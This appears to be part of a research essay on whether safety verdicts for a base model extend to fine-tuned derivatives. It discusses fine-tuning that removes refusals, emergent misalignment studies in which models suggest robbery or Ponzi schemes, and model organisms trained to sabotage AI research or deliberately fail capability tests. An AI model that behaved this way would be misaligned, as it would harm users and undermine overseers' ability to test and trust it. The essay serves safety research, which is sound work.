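The condition has to hold separately for every danger, because each has its own threshold and its own score. A biology score of 42 gives almost no information about a derivative trained to manipulate people. If the developer never tested manipulation, it has no L from which to estimate a shortfall and no margin to compare the shortfall with. The original model may still be harmless in that area, but the developer hasn't shown that it is.

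### When the verdict depends on safeguards

A developer can still release a model that has crossed a threshold if its safeguards are good enough, but this verdict doesn't cover the model's derivatives. The original's ability is already above θ, so A(M, d + e) is too, which leaves no safety margin. A particular derivative may be worse at the dangerous subject, but the verdict on the original is no reason to expect that.

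Anthropic warned in version 2.2 of its policy that a model may be unable to pass safeguard tests once untrusted people have its weights or can fine-tune it without moderation. A safeguard test that uses only prompts measures how hard it is to get past the model's refusals, and someone who can retrain the model doesn't have to get past them.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying how often the model responds to dangerous questions by how well it does on harmless questions that need similar knowledge. A model that gets 60% of the harmless questions right and responds to 5% of the dangerous ones has an effective capability of 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%. If fine-tuning removes most of the refusals, so that the model responds to 95% of the dangerous questions, the figure rises to 57% without any gain in knowledge.

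The product is only a rough estimate, and it will be too high if the model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. But it shows that a below-threshold verdict depends on low ability, which is hard to raise, while a verdict based on refusals depends on a low response rate, which is easy to raise. In the two model families that the toolkit's developers studied, the gap between versions with and without safeguards grew with model size.

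Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without an attacker's involvement, and Google DeepMind notes that even harmless-looking training data can remove them. One likely reason is that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answer. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four small models on harmless tasks, harmful replies generally became more common early in training and then less common again. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as before. A developer therefore can't assume that a customer stopped training at a point when the model was safe.

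Some safeguards are outside the weights and can survive fine-tuning. If the derivative runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still filter its answers, watch for suspicious use and ban customers. It can also inspect the training data or mix in examples of refusals. That may be why Anthropic's warning concerned *unmoderated* fine-tuning. These protections need new tests, because Google DeepMind expects dangerous training data to be harder to recognize than dangerous prompts. None of the external safeguards remain once somebody has the weights on their own computer.

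### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far more than its capabilities. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general.

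Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each subject, with correct and incorrect answers. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to someone who needed money quickly. Training on the correct answers didn't have this effect.

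The OpenAI researchers traced the change to patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to characters in its pretraining text. One of them, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. On this account, the bad advice made the model more likely to imitate malicious characters it had already learned, rather than teaching it to be malicious.

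*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that training on human-written documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on machine-written questions and answers based on the same documents did. A developer therefore can't predict how a derivative will behave just by checking whether its training data discuss bad behavior.

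Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured conduct and ability together. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and tested eight kinds of bad behavior on subjects outside the training data. If a model misbehaved at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its misalignment shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

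A rise in the misbehavior rate from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5, because 60% is halfway between 20% and 100%. The change in ability is the average change on three general tests: science questions, arithmetic problems and following instructions. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Misalignment shift, all behaviors | Misalignment shift, weapons questions | Change in general ability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
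|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.176 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.080 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.036 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.035 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.024 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.053 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.000 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

General ability changed by less than two points in six of the eight models, but the misalignment shift in those six ranged from almost zero to 0.306. No model's general ability rose by more than 1.3 points. Some of Ministral's large misalignment shift may reflect lost competence, since a model that gets more facts wrong can look dishonest. Qwen3.8-27B may have been hard to change because the fine-tuning method applied to only some of its parts.

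The weapons column gives the shift in harmful answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This shift was generally the smallest of the eight, but the column doesn't show whether the answers would have worked. The ability tests were general, so they can't rule out a gain in a hazardous subject. Their results fit the expectation that training on bad advice adds little skill.

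*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) offers clearer evidence that a model's conduct can change greatly within a single training run while its ability barely changes. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code and saved copies along the way. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps and showed no significant misalignment compared with a copy trained on secure code. It became sharply more misaligned in the later steps, when it had little left to learn about the task.

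Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually keep fine-tuning from making a model misaligned by stopping the training early. This worked with little loss of skill in five of the seven runs where training on insecure code had caused misalignment. It didn't work for training on reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models they tried misaligned before the models had learned most of the task. Insecure code had consistently caused misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models became more misaligned in their experiments, while Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size. The two groups used different training data and questions, so their results don't directly conflict.

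The inequality has no useful version for conduct. Someone with a modest budget could train very bad behavior into a capable model, whatever the original was like, so a limit set by the worst such behavior would exclude almost nothing. A little training can also improve conduct. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless training examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by fine-tuning a model on insecure code.

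### Models deliberately trained to misbehave

Safety researchers sometimes train a model to lie, sabotage work or give harmful advice so they can study the behavior and learn to detect it. They call these models "model organisms". The password-locked models and most of the misaligned models in the previous section are examples.

A finding that the original model is below a capability threshold usually also holds for a derivative whose training data adds no relevant knowledge. The clearest case is the version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice. GPT-4o wrote the training answers itself, so the data contained no knowledge from a stronger model, and the subject had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. If testers had removed GPT-4o's refusals and found it well below a biology threshold, they would have no reason to think that training on 6,000 wrong answers about cars had brought it closer.

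The situation is different when the misbehavior requires skill. To study a model that secretly sabotages AI research, researchers may first have to train it on thousands of research tasks. AI research is one of the subjects with a capability threshold. Similarly, a model that learns to hide its hacking may need to practice hacking. Researchers should then treat the model like the biology company's derivative and compare its training with what the original model's testers did.

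The verdict gives no information about how a derivative will behave, even if the testers used a helpful-only model. Wang and colleagues' helpful-only GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7%, all of it from a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After training on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the safety-trained version did. In similar experiments with reinforcement learning, helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than safety-trained ones. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to make a helpful-only model for capability tests, a flawed reward could therefore produce a test model that behaves worse than the model the developer will release.

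One research model's behavior is also a poor guide to another's. Many studies summarize misalignment as a single rate, based on a handful of questions. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates and found that in 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts on at least one behavior differed by more than 0.2. Models trained on some datasets had a rate of zero even though they had become noticeably more deceptive or discriminatory.

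A research model is most dangerous when the original it was made from is above a capability threshold. The original may have been acceptable because it refused harmful requests and had no evident tendency to cause harm, and the researchers have deliberately removed one or both of those protections. Another capability test would add little because the research model's ability isn't in doubt, but the researchers need to contain it.

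### Should researchers test these models again?

The best reason to retest a research model's abilities is that a mistake in the verdict on the original model matters more for the research model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model would attempt something harmful on its own in one task out of 10,000, and a research model would do so in one out of two. If testers overlooked a dangerous ability, the research model is 5,000 times more likely to attempt to use it on a given task. A developer can therefore tolerate less uncertainty about the research model's abilities than about those of a well-behaved model.

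Retesting a derivative could also expose an error in the verdict on the original model. Fine-tuning sometimes brings out ability that the original had but did not show in tests. If a derivative scores 55 on a test where the original's best score was 42, and its fine-tuning had nothing to do with the test's subject, the testers probably missed some of the original's ability. They should then reconsider the original and all its other derivatives.

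The main argument against retesting a fine-tuned derivative is that a low score would be hard to believe. Its makers may have trained it to deceive people, so it could fail deliberately. The original is easier to test, and testers can use the inequality to apply its result to the derivative. A high score on a retest would still be informative, since a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks, but researchers would mostly be running expensive tests that teach them something only if the score is high.

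Fully assessing every derivative would also make some research too expensive. Domingues and colleagues made 104 fine-tuned models for one study, which they couldn't have done if each model had needed a full dangerous-capability assessment, with laboratory experts and long agent tasks. Requiring those assessments wouldn't have made anyone much safer, because these were open models that anyone else could have trained in the same way.

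On balance, the case against routine retesting is stronger when the original model is well below the thresholds and the fine-tuning is short, covers a harmless subject and uses no material from stronger models. Researchers can check these conditions in their own records in a few minutes. If any condition isn't met, they should at least rerun the tests in the affected subject on a copy of the fine-tuned model that they have also trained to answer correctly. When the original was close to a threshold, even a small unexplained gain is worth investigating.

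A fine-tuned derivative's behavior needs its own tests, whatever the verdict on the original model. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research make a strong argument that those models haven't been "deliberately or inadvertently trained with dangerous goals", or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers of a deliberately misaligned model can't make the first argument, so they have to rely on the model's limited ability, containment, or both.

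They should also be careful about declaring a research model cured of misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà merged a model trained on bad medical advice with a harmless one, giving the harmless one 40% of the weight. The merged model kept only 10% of the first model's general misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give harmful medical advice. Someone who tested the merged model only with general questions might conclude that it was safe and use it to answer patients' questions.
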